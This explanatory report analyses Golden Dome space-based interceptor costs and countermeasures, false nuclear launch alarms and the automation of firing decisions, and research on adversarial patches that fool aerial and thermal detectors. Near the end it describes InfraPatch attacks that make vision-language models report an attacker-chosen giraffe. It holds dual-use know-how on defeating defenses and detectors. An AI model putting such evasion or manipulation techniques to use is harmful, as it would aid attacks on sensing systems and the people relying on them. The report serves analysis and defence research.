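The simplest response is to launch more missiles together. In the North Korean case, each additional missile with a 100-second burn requires about 1,400 more interceptors in orbit. *Golden Dome* (Lamb 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that countering one more ICBM from orbit would cost about 1,000 times as much as the missile. North Korea would still have to pay for each missile and warhead, but China has already built hundreds of silos. Lair and colleagues calculate that the United States would need about 27,300 interceptors to counter the 110 silos in China's densest field, assuming an interceptor speed of 4 kilometers per second and a 30-second release time. That is more than two and a half times the size of Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit. It would cost $118 billion at first, then $24 billion a year to replace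 satellites, which last only about five years in such low orbits.

A salvo also uses up the interceptors overhead. An attacker could then fire mobile missiles from farther along the same orbit, through the gap the first wave opened. Lair and colleagues note that a defender could guard against this by putting interceptors on several tracks.

Shortening the burn is more effective, and the known penalties are small. Garwin's 100-second missile weighs about 5% more than a slower-burning one. A report to an early Strategic Defense Initiative panel reportedly found that a solid-fuel ICBM could burn out in 60 seconds while losing less than 20% of its payload. An interceptor released 45 seconds after launch would then have 15 seconds to reach the missile. The larger drawback is probably that a new missile program would take years and need flight tests that the United States could watch.

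An attacker can also shorten the burn without building a new missile, by aiming at a closer target. Lamb calculates that North Korea's Hwasong-18, which can burn for 170 seconds, needs only 158 seconds to reach Seattle and 137 to reach Fairbanks, Alaska. With interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers per second and a release time of 45 seconds, defending Fairbanks would take nearly twice as many interceptors as defending against a full 170-second burn.

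Missiles with several warheads have another weakness. They usually carry the warheads on a single small stage, called a bus, which releases them one at a time after the engines stop. An interceptor that hits the bus early can still stop most of them. Lair and colleagues allow 100 seconds for the release and find that 2,646 interceptors would cover 34 of Russia's planned Sarmat missiles, the successor to the SS-18. Without that extra time, the formula gives about 5,500 interceptors.

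The attacker can eliminate most of this extra time by giving each warhead its own small propulsion stage. These stages add weight, so the missile can carry less, though Lair and colleagues don't say how much less. Russia tested this arrangement on a Yars missile in 2017, and some analysts think China's new DF-61 uses it. It doesn't help a missile with one warhead, because that missile can release its warhead as soon as the engines stop.

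The low cost estimate for Sarmat is misleading because it counts a missile as stopped if an interceptor arrives before the missile releases its last warhead, by which time most of the others could be on their way. The report's text also gives the price of a doubled constellation, with two interceptors for each missile, as about $4 billion, while its cost table implies about $23 billion.

Unarmed boosters let an attacker launch a larger salvo for less money. They need no warhead and only rudimentary guidance, so each should cost considerably less than a real missile, but nobody has published a price. If a defense fires 45 seconds after launch, a rocket has to resemble an ICBM only until then to draw an interceptor. Lair and colleagues suggest that China could gradually deplete a constellation by launching research rockets whose exhaust looks like that of a missile's first stage. A defense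 that waited until 75 seconds would be harder to fool, because the first stage of a real solid-fuel missile has burned out by then, but it would need many more interceptors.

Finally, the attacker can shoot at the interceptors. Short-range missiles could destroy the few that are due to pass over a launch site. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where scientists had conceived Brilliant Pebbles, estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to 1 in favor of small ground-launched weapons over undefended interceptors. The finding deserves some weight because it counted against the laboratory's own project. But Lair and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that China and Russia have tested cost much more than those in the study. Attacking the interceptors would also warn the defender, as would attacking the tracking satellites. Lasers or a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable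 interceptors too.

### The cost estimates of 2026

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) is the most detailed official estimate. It puts the total at $1.2 trillion, most of it for space-based interceptors. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the office assumed 7,800 interceptors at an average of $22 million each, with about 1,600 replacements a year, for a total of $743 billion over 20 years. Defense One reports that the system would cost $448 billion without the space-based interceptors.

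For that money, the interceptors could engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, with two shots at each. That is 780 satellites per missile. If the constellation grew in proportion, each missile an enemy added to its salvo would cost the United States about $17 billion, excluding replacement satellites.

The budget office's absentee ratio is 390 (7,800 divided by 20). Lamb's *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a conference talk, gives 4,000 for a single solid-fuel missile, and Lamb's other talk that month gives about 6,000 for a system that an enemy could not easily spoof. The release time probably explains much of the gap. Lamb allows 75 seconds, and Lair and colleagues infer from their own model that the budget office used about 15. For a missile that burns for three minutes, the office's total would rise from 7,800 interceptors to about 11,700 if the release time were 45 seconds instead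 of 15, and to about 19,000 if it were 75 seconds.

Price estimates also vary widely. Lair and colleagues deliberately chose a very low price of $1.3 million per interceptor, based on a 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles. The Navy's Standard Missile-3 Block IIA, which also carries a kill vehicle into space, costs nearly $30 million. At the budget office's $22 million, the 5,646 interceptors for the North Korean case would cost $124 billion instead of $24 billion. Using Booz Allen's figure of about $10 million per satellite, Wright estimated that Brilliant Swarms would cost $85 billion to $105 billion over 20 years. The firm's own total is only $25 billion because it covers just the first set of satellites.

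The Pentagon has not published a design, so none of these figures is an estimate of what it will build. Tom Karako of CSIS told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the budget office does not know what Golden Dome will cost, "and to their credit, they say so". General Guetlein told lawmakers in April that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase interceptors if it could not do so affordably. That makes the very high totals less likely, but mainly because the United States might build a small constellation or none.

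### The case for building them

Obering (2026), in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s. Obering once ran the Missile Defense Agency and now advises Booz Allen, and so has an interest in the outcome, but the argument has some force. Launching thousands of satellites was unrealistic in 1990, but Starlink now has more than 10,000.

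In May 2025 the budget office found that lower launch prices cut its highest estimate for an earlier design from $831 billion to $542 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Further price drops would save much less, because the 2026 estimate already assumes $500 per kilogram, well below current prices, and at that rate launches account for less than 5% of the cost of the interceptors. Lower launch prices would make a large difference only if the satellites were very cheap, as in the calculation by Lair and colleagues, where launch at today's prices makes up about 70% of the $4.3 million cost of each 4-kilometer-per-second satellite.

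Firing interceptors sooner is a promising technical idea. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, simulated interceptors that launch as soon as the defense identifies a threat and correct their course on the way. Wright objects that an interceptor fired too early must be heavier, because it needs more propellant to correct its aim. Priedhorsky and Wells propose motors whose thrust the interceptor can vary in flight. If that works, firing early could substantially reduce the number of satellites needed, though it would leave people almost no time to decide whether to fire. Their study does not address how to detect the missile launch early enough, which is the harder problem when there are clouds.

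Space-based interceptors make the most sense against a small attack with old missiles. North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the 2003 physicists' study allowed a release time of 65 seconds for such missiles. About 550 interceptors with a speed of 4 kilometers per second would give one shot at each of four Hwasong-15s. That number is manageable, but North Korea also has the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. One shot at each of four of those, with a release time of 45 seconds, would take about 1,800 interceptors. North Korea roughly tripled the number needed without having to design a missile specifically to beat interceptors in orbit.

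A small constellation would also offer some protection against an accidental launch. Wright objects to partial coverage because an attacker can wait until no interceptor is within reach, but an accidental launch wouldn't be timed that way. If the interceptors covered a quarter of the sky, there would be about a one-in-four chance that one was within reach. Whether that is worth tens of billions of dollars depends on the likelihood of such an accident, which is unknown.

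Supporters of missile defense also argue that it can deter an attack without being reliable. A government that planned to fire one or two missiles to intimidate the United States could not be sure that any would arrive, and would risk its own destruction for a failed attack. This argument is good for a constellation without gaps but much weaker for one with gaps, because an attacker who can see when no interceptor is within reach can fire then with little uncertainty. The attacker could also reduce the uncertainty by firing more missiles, and the budget office warned that a new defense could prompt countries such as North Korea to build more of them.

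The best argument for space-based interceptors is that they don't have to stop every missile, because other defenses can deal with the rest. Destroying a missile during boost removes its decoys as well as its warhead. Suppose ten missiles each carry one warhead and 20 decoys. If the orbiting interceptors destroy seven, the ground-based defense faces 63 objects instead of 210. If it stops half the warheads it faces, one or two get through instead of five.

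That calculation works only if the attacking missiles don't outnumber the interceptors within reach. The budget office's constellation would have about 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site, so it could stop at most about 20 missiles launched from there at once, even if every shot hit. In a salvo of 100, at least 80 or so would go on to release their warheads and decoys, and the ground-based defense would have 44 interceptors to stop them.

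## False launch alarms, from the Soviet case of 1983 to automated interception

An interceptor meant to hit a missile during boost has to fire within about a minute of launch, when the defense has little evidence except a bright spot in a satellite's view. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite and its software misidentified sunlight as an American nuclear attack. No enemy caused the error. The officer on duty judged the alarm false, but he had much more time than a boost-phase defense would have.

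### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union's warning radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which gave leaders about 15 minutes to respond. Infrared satellites called Oko ("eye") were meant to extend that to about 30 minutes by detecting the launch itself. They entered service in late 1982, before the system was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

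Nine satellites in long, narrow orbits took turns watching the American missile fields. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellites viewed the fields at a low angle instead of straight down, which normally filtered out sunlight well. Sunlight reflected from the ground had to cross a long stretch of air, which absorbed much of its infrared, while a missile's exhaust would soon climb above most of that air and stand out.

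Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up. It was still daylight at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, and the satellite, the base and the sun were in line. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over the base acted like mirrors and sent a strong reflection toward the satellite, with little air above them to absorb it. Their explanation is a reconstruction, but an account published by the National Security Archive also mentions an investigation that blamed sunlight reflected off cloud tops.

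The computer registered one launch, then four more as other clouds began to reflect sunlight. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that it rated the alert's reliability as "highest". By his account, the signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. If each check had independently caught half of all false alarms, 28 checks would have let through about one in 270 million. The checks were evidently not independent. They probably all relied on the same satellite's data, so a reflection bright enough to pass one could easily pass the others. The five reported launches weren't independent evidence either, because the same alignment of sun and clouds produced them all.

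### Why Petrov judged the alarm false

Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also found it suspicious that the signal had passed every check so easily. Petrov knew the software unusually well because he was deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms. "We built the system to rule out the possibility of false alarms," he told TIME in 2015, but he still put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

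Accounts of that night often mention that ground radar had detected nothing. This was weak evidence at first, because missiles from Montana would not have risen above the radars' horizon until about 15 minutes after the satellites detected them. Petrov told the BBC that he became sure only after 23 minutes that the alarm was false. Radar provided a valuable independent check, but waiting for it used up about half of the warning time.

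A hypothetical calculation shows how much such a check can help. Suppose the chance that a real attack starts on any given day is one in 100,000, and the satellites never miss an attack but give a convincing false alarm once in 1,000 days. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a radar with the same error rates also reports an attack, and the two systems fail independently, the chance rises to about 91%. But if a shared cause makes the radar also report an attack in one out of ten of the satellites' false alarms, the chance rises to only about 9%.

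The Soviet Union seems to have improved its satellites along these lines. In 1984 it apparently began keeping a warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. Forden and colleagues note that this gave it two very different views of the American missile fields, and at least one would always be free of reflections.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The BBC describes retaliation as Soviet protocol, but in 1983 the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb a first strike before retaliating. Several higher headquarters would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet leaders would very probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory. That wait was a safeguard against false alarms, but a boost-phase defense can't wait.

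### The American alarms of 1980

A false alarm can also occur when every sensor is working correctly. On June 3, 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start their engines. A minute after that, NORAD, the headquarters that received data from all the warning satellites and radars, replied that no sensor had detected anything. The alert still lasted another half hour. At one point a Pentagon display falsely showed that 220 ICBMs had already landed, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

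*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centers messages giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. A faulty 47-cent chip inserted the digit 2 into these messages at random. Three days after the first alarm, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

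Officers at Strategic Air Command gave great weight to the faulty display, even though the data they could see directly from the satellites and some of the radars showed no attack. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because operators follow checklists that reflect what their commanders expect. In 1980 American commanders expected that a Soviet attack could come at any minute.

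### Could an adversary cause a false alarm?

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 alarms, worried that an adversary might insert false data into the system to confuse its operators. The 1980 fault showed that false data on a communication link can put nuclear bombers on alert. In November 1979, data from a training exercise had appeared on live American displays as a large Soviet attack, so the system could also accept false data that looked realistic. But both were internal accidents, so they don't show that an outsider could get in. Hackers have since disabled terminals on a civilian satellite network and taken over a simulated satellite in a contest. There seems to be no public case of anyone planting a false attack in a working missile-warning system.

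Using light to deceive the satellite itself is also conjecture. The 1983 alarm showed that light from something other than a missile can pass the checks, but it took a rare alignment that nobody could arrange on purpose. An artificial source would have to match a missile's brightness, color and movement as seen from every satellite watching. The 1997 laser test saturated a sensor, which is much easier than making it register a convincing launch.

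Launching a real rocket is the method that clearly works for causing a false alarm. In 1995 Russia went on high alert after its radar detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the Northern Lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar operators. An adversary could try this deliberately with a rocket that resembles a missile, without access to any computer.

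A country normally has little reason to fake an attack on a nuclear-armed enemy, since the enemy might retaliate. It could gain more by causing repeated small false alarms that teach operators to distrust their screens. Warning operators about false data may also lead them to dismiss a real attack.

An adversary has a stronger motive to fake a missile attack against an automated defense than against a nuclear warning system. If software fires at anything that looks like an attacking missile, the adversary can use up the defense's interceptors by launching cheap boosters, with much less risk of nuclear retaliation.

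### Machine learning in nuclear warning

No government seems to have disclosed using machine learning to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way, so the debate is mostly about what might go wrong. Podvig suggests that the design of the warning network and the assumptions behind it may matter more than whether the software counts as AI, but he sees a danger in software that nobody can explain. In 1980, officers who doubted the display could call NORAD, which checked the sensors. If the display had shown an AI system's assessment and NORAD had not known how the system reached it, a call might not have resolved their doubts.

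Training data is another difficulty. A participant at CSIS's February 2026 event *Golden Dome One Year In* pointed out that warning crews are now well practiced at detecting and tracking real launches. Iran has fired well over a thousand ballistic missiles since the event. Software could learn what a launch looks like from recordings of such launches, but there are few examples of mirror-like clouds and none of a large ICBM attack. It might therefore identify familiar launches very accurately but misclassify a rare event with high confidence.

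The Pentagon now wants commercial tracking software to provide a confidence score, but such a score would not necessarily reveal a false alarm. In 1983, the Soviet computer gave its false alarm the highest rating it had. Testers can check whether alerts rated 99% certain are right 99% of the time, but only for events that happen often enough to provide an adequate sample.

### What a slow or a hasty decision costs

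Lair and colleagues write that a release time of 15 seconds, the shortest they considered, would leave "functionally no decision time". Achieving that time would require a breakthrough in sensing and highly automated command and control. They warn that such a system might fire at peaceful space launches or at sounding rockets, which are small research rockets that fall back without reaching orbit.

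The 1980 alarm suggests that human checks can take too long for boost-phase interception. Strategic Air Command took two minutes to give its first order, and NORAD took three to report that no sensor had detected an attack. North Korea's Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, so a defense that waited three minutes would miss the boost phase.

Delays of a minute or less also reduce the number of interceptors that can reach a missile. The Congressional Budget Office's constellation would have about 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site if they fired after 15 seconds. For a missile that burns for three minutes, the number falls to about 13 if the decision takes 30 seconds longer, and to about eight if it takes a minute longer. With only eight interceptors in reach, at least two missiles in a salvo of ten would escape.

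A hasty decision does the most harm in peacetime, when almost every launch is harmless. In 1979 and 1980, the American command centers held conferences on roughly 1,500 to 2,000 events a year and judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening to North America. If a modern system saw 300 harmless rockets a year and mistook 1% of them for attacking missiles, it would fire at three a year. Limiting this to one harmless rocket every ten years would require an error rate of one in 3,000, and even that would not cover rockets that an adversary had designed to fool the system.

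Firing an interceptor by mistake is much less dangerous than launching a nuclear weapon by mistake, which is a fair argument for automation. But a mistaken interception could destroy a satellite or kill astronauts, and during a crisis Russia or China might take the loss of its rocket as the start of a war.

### Guetlein's plan and its supporters' doubts

At a conference on September 14, 2026, General Guetlein spoke of keeping humans fully in the loop in peacetime. He added that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more ..." Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, had gone further the year before, arguing that defending against massed missile attacks requires systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

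Automated systems can follow fixed rules instead of using machine learning. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September that senior military leaders see a key role for AI, but the Pentagon has not said which decisions AI would make. Some of the planned gains in speed would not reduce human control, because moving data faster would leave a person more time to decide. Defense One described Pentagon slides that attribute today's delays to slow communication between parts of the system.

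Gopalaswamy and Dant call Golden Dome "the right program" and accept that orbiting interceptors will leave no time for a human to decide on each shot. But in October 2026 they objected that Guetlein had described a slider "without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take on its own, and what happens if an adversary learns what moves the slider. They want the government to write and rehearse the rules in advance, and to ensure that no single company controls the software that applies them.

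The hardest problem may be that an adversary could exploit automation that increases with the number of launches. It could fire a few harmless rockets to switch the automation on and then send bait, or attack without warning while the system was still on its peacetime setting. Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop this kind of surprise attack, but its interceptors will mostly hit missiles later in flight, so people should have minutes to decide. The problem becomes much worse once orbiting interceptors join the system.

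Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest Israel's Home Front Command as a model. There, a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds without human approval, under rules that Israel wrote beforehand and has rehearsed against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports their call for rehearsal, but a false interception destroys a rocket, which is more serious than sending people to a shelter with a false siren. Israel has also had far more practice than the United States will get with ICBMs.

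The Pentagon has begun to test the links between sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson told DefenseScoop that one aim of the program's first large tests was to validate new "sensor-to-shooter linkages". Those tests may not have covered the rules for when to fire.

### Remedies and the time they take

| Remedy | Time added after launch |
|---|---|
| Second satellite watching from another angle | Almost none if it is already watching |
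| Confirmation by a radar 1,000 kilometers away | Over a minute |
| List of launches announced in advance | Almost none |
| Human approval of each shot | 30 seconds in Wright's estimate, minutes in 1980 |
| Automatic firing only at certain launches | Up to about 15 seconds, to establish the missile's direction |
| Firing at once, with a person able to call off the shot | None |

Checking an alarm with a second satellite adds the least delay and would probably have prevented the 1983 alarm. It helps less if both satellites use the same software, and not at all against a real rocket used as bait. Radar is a more independent check because it does not rely on infrared light, but the Earth's curve hides the missile from a distant radar until it is tens of kilometers up, when much of the boost phase is over.

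Launch notices can prevent false alarms like the Norwegian one if they reach the people or software making the decision. A 1988 agreement committed the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead, but North Korea can't be relied on to announce its launches. An attacker could also announce a space launch as cover for a missile, so the defense would have to check that the rocket was following the announced path.

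Human approval is worth the delay only if the person can tell when the software is wrong. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to improve the missile defense capabilities of the United States* calls for "a clear human chain of command", which would establish who is responsible without necessarily putting a person in charge of each shot. An article in The Space Review proposes specifying what military AI systems should be able to show about their reasoning. Nobody could study an explanation in 15 seconds, so for orbiting interceptors these explanations would mainly help testers beforehand and investigators afterward.

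Rules that limit automatic firing can save time, but they have to suit the kind of attack expected. Petrov's reasoning that nobody starts a war with five missiles would be a bad rule for Golden Dome, which is supposed to stop small attacks. The speaker at the CSIS event worried that China might fire "one shot at the U.S. to test our resolve". A geographic rule looks more promising. The United States could allow automatic firing at launches from North Korea, which sends up few space rockets, and require human approval for launches from Russia and China. However, that would slow the defense against the two countries with the larger arsenals.

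Firing at once and deciding afterward would keep the interceptor's full reach. If an interceptor left 15 seconds after a Hwasong-18 launch, a person would have at most about two and a half minutes to call it off, and less if the missile was close. The interceptor would need a reliable radio link, which an adversary could jam, and designers would have to choose whether it attacks or breaks off when the link fails. Every false alarm would also use up an interceptor, so an adversary could still bait the system into wasting them.

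## Adversarial patches against aerial and infrared object detectors

Researchers can make machine-learning software that finds objects in images miss or misidentify a target. Their main tool is the *adversarial patch*, a physical object or pattern placed on or near the target. Patches have hidden cars from software analyzing images taken from above, and people from software analyzing thermal images. Most of these tests took place at short range, and the attackers usually knew exactly how the software worked.

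### Why a detector errs where a person would not

Engineers train a detector by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its output matches the labels on its training images. They don't define a car for it, so it may rely on anything in the images that tends to appear with cars, including fine textures that people never notice. It gives each part of a new image a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the threshold for a detection is often 0.5.

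Small changes to an image can change that score a lot because so many numbers feed into it. A color image 256 pixels wide and 256 high contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that they all affect the score equally strongly. If every number changes slightly at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically proportional to the square root of 196,608. If someone chooses each change so that it lowers the score, all the effects add up. The total effect is then about 440 times as large as that of random changes of the same size, and a person may not notice either kind of change. Real detectors are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly the same way.

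An attacker usually can't alter the pixels inside someone else's camera, but can place a patch in the scene that changes a small area of the image a great deal, rather than changing the whole image slightly. A patch on a car's roof may look like an odd poster to a person, yet lower the detector's score for the car so much that it no longer counts as a detection.

The patch has to work from many angles and in different light, so the attacker looks for the pattern that gives the lowest confidence on average:

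P* = arg min over P of E[ s(x, P, v) ]

Here P is a pattern, x is a scene containing the target, v is the viewing conditions, and s is the detector's confidence that the target is there. E is the average over many scenes and views, and P* is the pattern that minimizes this average. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states the aim in essentially this form for thermal images. A low average doesn't guarantee that the patch works in every view.

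In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the detector and can calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the detector's output and has to search by trial and error.

### Hiding cars from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared how well patches work on a computer and in the real world. They ran a white-box attack on YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, after training it further on more than 25,000 overhead pictures of cars. For the computer tests, they inserted patches into photographs of a street taken from 40 meters up, placing them on a car's roof, on the ground around it, or on the ground on two sides of it.

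The researchers measured how much the patches reduced the detector's confidence and its average precision, which combines the share of real cars it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Without patches, the average precision was 56%.

| Position of the patch | Average precision, optimized pattern | Average precision, random pattern | Drop in confidence, optimized pattern | Drop in confidence, random pattern |
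|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6% | 20% | 73% | 29% |
| Around the car | 7% | 27% | 86% | 21% |
| On two sides | 11% | 40% | 67% | 16% |

The optimized patches nearly disabled the detector, but a random pattern on the roof also cut average precision by 36 percentage points, and optimizing the pattern cut it by only another 14. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimized patterns. Average precision supports this only for the patches on two sides of the car, but the confidence scores support it better.

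Another of their conclusions depends on the measure used. They report that preparing the patches with simulated rain, fog and snow weakened the attack, because the detector's confidence fell less. But the detector's average precision fell further with those patches in all three positions.

The real-world results in Woo and Lee's article come from an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Woo and Lee describe the filming as their own, but their results table cites the 2021 study, and all eleven confidence ratios and the numbers of video frames are identical. The two papers therefore report only one real-world experiment, which is five years old.

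Du and colleagues printed adversarial patches, fitted them to three cars, and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone 60 meters up. Two earlier studies of aerial images, from 2018 and 2020, had tested patches only on a computer. A year after Du's experiment, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) called patches the most frequently used physical attack.

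| Scene and patch | Drop in confidence on the computer | Drop in confidence in the real scene |
|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 66 to 80% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The roof patch worked about as well on a real street as in digital tests. The patch around the car outperformed it in digital tests but did worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the patch around the car works by changing the car's surroundings, so it must be positioned precisely relative to the car. Software can do this every time, but outdoors the viewing angle changes and people place the patch slightly wrong. A roof patch moves with the car and stays visible from above.

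This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and it doesn't account for the results in the car park, where the roof patch cut the detector's confidence by 79% for a blue car in the shade but by only 25% for a white car in the sun. The color of the car, the light or the printing may matter as much as the position of the patch. The experiment used only three cars, so it can't separate these causes.

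A drop in confidence doesn't always hide the car. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and a car normally scores 0.9, a 25% drop leaves it at about 0.68, so the detector still finds it. A 75% drop brings it to about 0.23, well below the threshold. Du and colleagues did not film any cars with random patterns for comparison, so some of the weaker results may have little to do with the adversarial pattern.

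They concluded that patches are a realistic threat to the analysis of satellite images, but they filmed from no higher than 60 meters. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimeters across, so the roof patch, at about 1.2 by 0.8 meters, would cover only about 11 of them. Very little of the original 32,000-pixel pattern would survive at that resolution.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains why distance weakens patches. As a patch takes up fewer pixels, neighboring colors blend, and the fine detail that misleads the detector disappears. The US Air Force's research office funded the work, which aims to make patches that lose less detail. An attacker can also use a bigger patch, which is easier on a missile launcher than on a car.

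### Attacks on infrared detectors

A thermal camera records heat, so a printed color pattern has little effect on it. The attacker has to make parts of the target appear warmer or cooler. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, did this to hide people from thermal detectors. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, did the same in *AdvDyn*.

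In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues attacked ordinary cameras instead. Many of these cameras also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, so the team projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *InfraPatch*, attacked vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them.

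| Work | Target | Distance | Attacker's knowledge | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | People, thermal camera | More than 25 meters | Full | Over 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | People, thermal camera | Mostly 2 to 8 meters | Full | 94% indoors, 82% in a field, 53% in a city |
| *Thermal Topology Collapse* | People, thermal camera | Several distances | Output only | 93% |
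| Zimmer and colleagues | Traffic signs, ordinary camera | Several distances, including from a moving car | Output only | Up to 100% |
| *InfraPatch* | Ten vision-language models | None (computer only) | Full | 86 to 100% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because each team defined success differently. Yong and colleagues point out that many earlier infrared studies counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 0.7. When the threshold drops to 0.4, the success rate of such attacks can fall from over 90% to below 20%. Lowering the threshold is therefore a simple defense against weak patches, though it also produces more false alarms. The 88% in the table uses a threshold of 0.5.

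Surroundings also strongly affect how well a patch works. Chen and colleagues' general-purpose patch worked much less well in a city than indoors, so they designed separate patches for fields and cities. The field patch hid people 91% of the time in a field but only 31% in a city, where the city patch hid them 80% of the time. The team then built a patch that could switch electrically between patterns. It succeeded 82% of the time in a field and 56% in a city, about the same as the fixed general-purpose patch. These results contradict the article's description of the transfer from computer to device as "lossless".

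The attack on vision-language models is worrying because it made them report an object the attacker had chosen, whereas a patch that hides a car only removes one from the output. The chosen object was a giraffe in every test. With a patch covering about 5% of the picture, the models labeled the image a giraffe, mentioned one in a caption, or answered "yes" when asked whether one was present. An analyst relying on such a model could receive a confident description of something that wasn't there.

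However, the researchers calculated a new patch for every image, using full knowledge of each model. Software had generated the 300 infrared images from ordinary photographs. The results show that the models have a weakness, but not that anyone could exploit it with a physical object.

### Attacking a model without a copy of it

An attacker who can't get a copy of a detector can design a patch against a similar one and hope it works on both. Chen and colleagues tested their patch on seven detectors. It hid people from YOLOv5 81% of the time but from YOLOv8, a later detector in the same series, only 24% of the time. The rate was 86% for RetinaNet, 60% for Faster R-CNN and 50% for DETR, which has a different architecture. The tests were done on a computer, so a printed patch might do worse.

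In visible light, Du and colleagues describe patches designed for YOLOv2 that worked poorly on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. *Thermal Topology Collapse* reports strong transfer across nine pedestrian detectors, so some patches probably transfer better than others. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the other side uses can't be sure a patch will work, and replacing the detector may defeat a patch that previously worked.

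White-box results are still relevant because many organizations build their software on public models. An attacker who guesses the right starting model may know much of what the attack requires without having the final version. Black-box attacks need less information, but the attacker must be able to submit many trial images and see the scores, which is easier with a car or a product on sale than with a secret military system.

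### Radar images and cloud detection

Synthetic aperture radar makes images by combining echoes collected as an aircraft or satellite moves, and it works at night and through cloud. Researchers have designed many "physical" attacks on software that recognizes vehicles in these images. But according to *SAIPAS* (2025), which also simulated its attacks, nobody had demonstrated one with real objects and a real radar. The radar supplies its own signal, so a printed picture doesn't work, and the attacker has to predict how objects will reflect that signal. The simulations may therefore leave out effects that would weaken a real attack.

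Another possible target is the cloud-detection software that some satellites use to discard cloudy images before transmission. Du and others from the same research team made a cloud detector report cloud over clear ground by digitally adding a pattern to satellite images. If someone could do this with a real object, the satellite might discard the image before an analyst saw it. Missile-warning sensors can't discard data so freely, so the result has little bearing on them.

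### How well defenses work

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to the detector's training data. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, tested an improved version on thermal street scenes. The average precision of an ordinary YOLOv8 detector fell from 82% on normal images to between 8% and 13% when attacks changed each pixel slightly. With the new training, it was between 67% and 71% under attack. The test assumed an attacker who knew the detector's internal calculations, but most attacks made only ten rounds of adjustments, and a longer search might have done more damage.

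The protection lowered the detector's score on normal images from 82% to 74%. It also varied by model, and the best version of SSD, an older detector, reached only 38% to 49% under the same attacks. These attacks made faint changes across the whole image, so the results don't show how well the detectors would resist a patch, which changes a small area much more.

Zhao and colleagues improved the training by using the fact that some kinds of object, such as people, are usually warmer than others, such as cars. That rule is sensible on a street, where hardly anyone tries to change how warm things are, but it would be less reliable against someone who can heat or cool a decoy.

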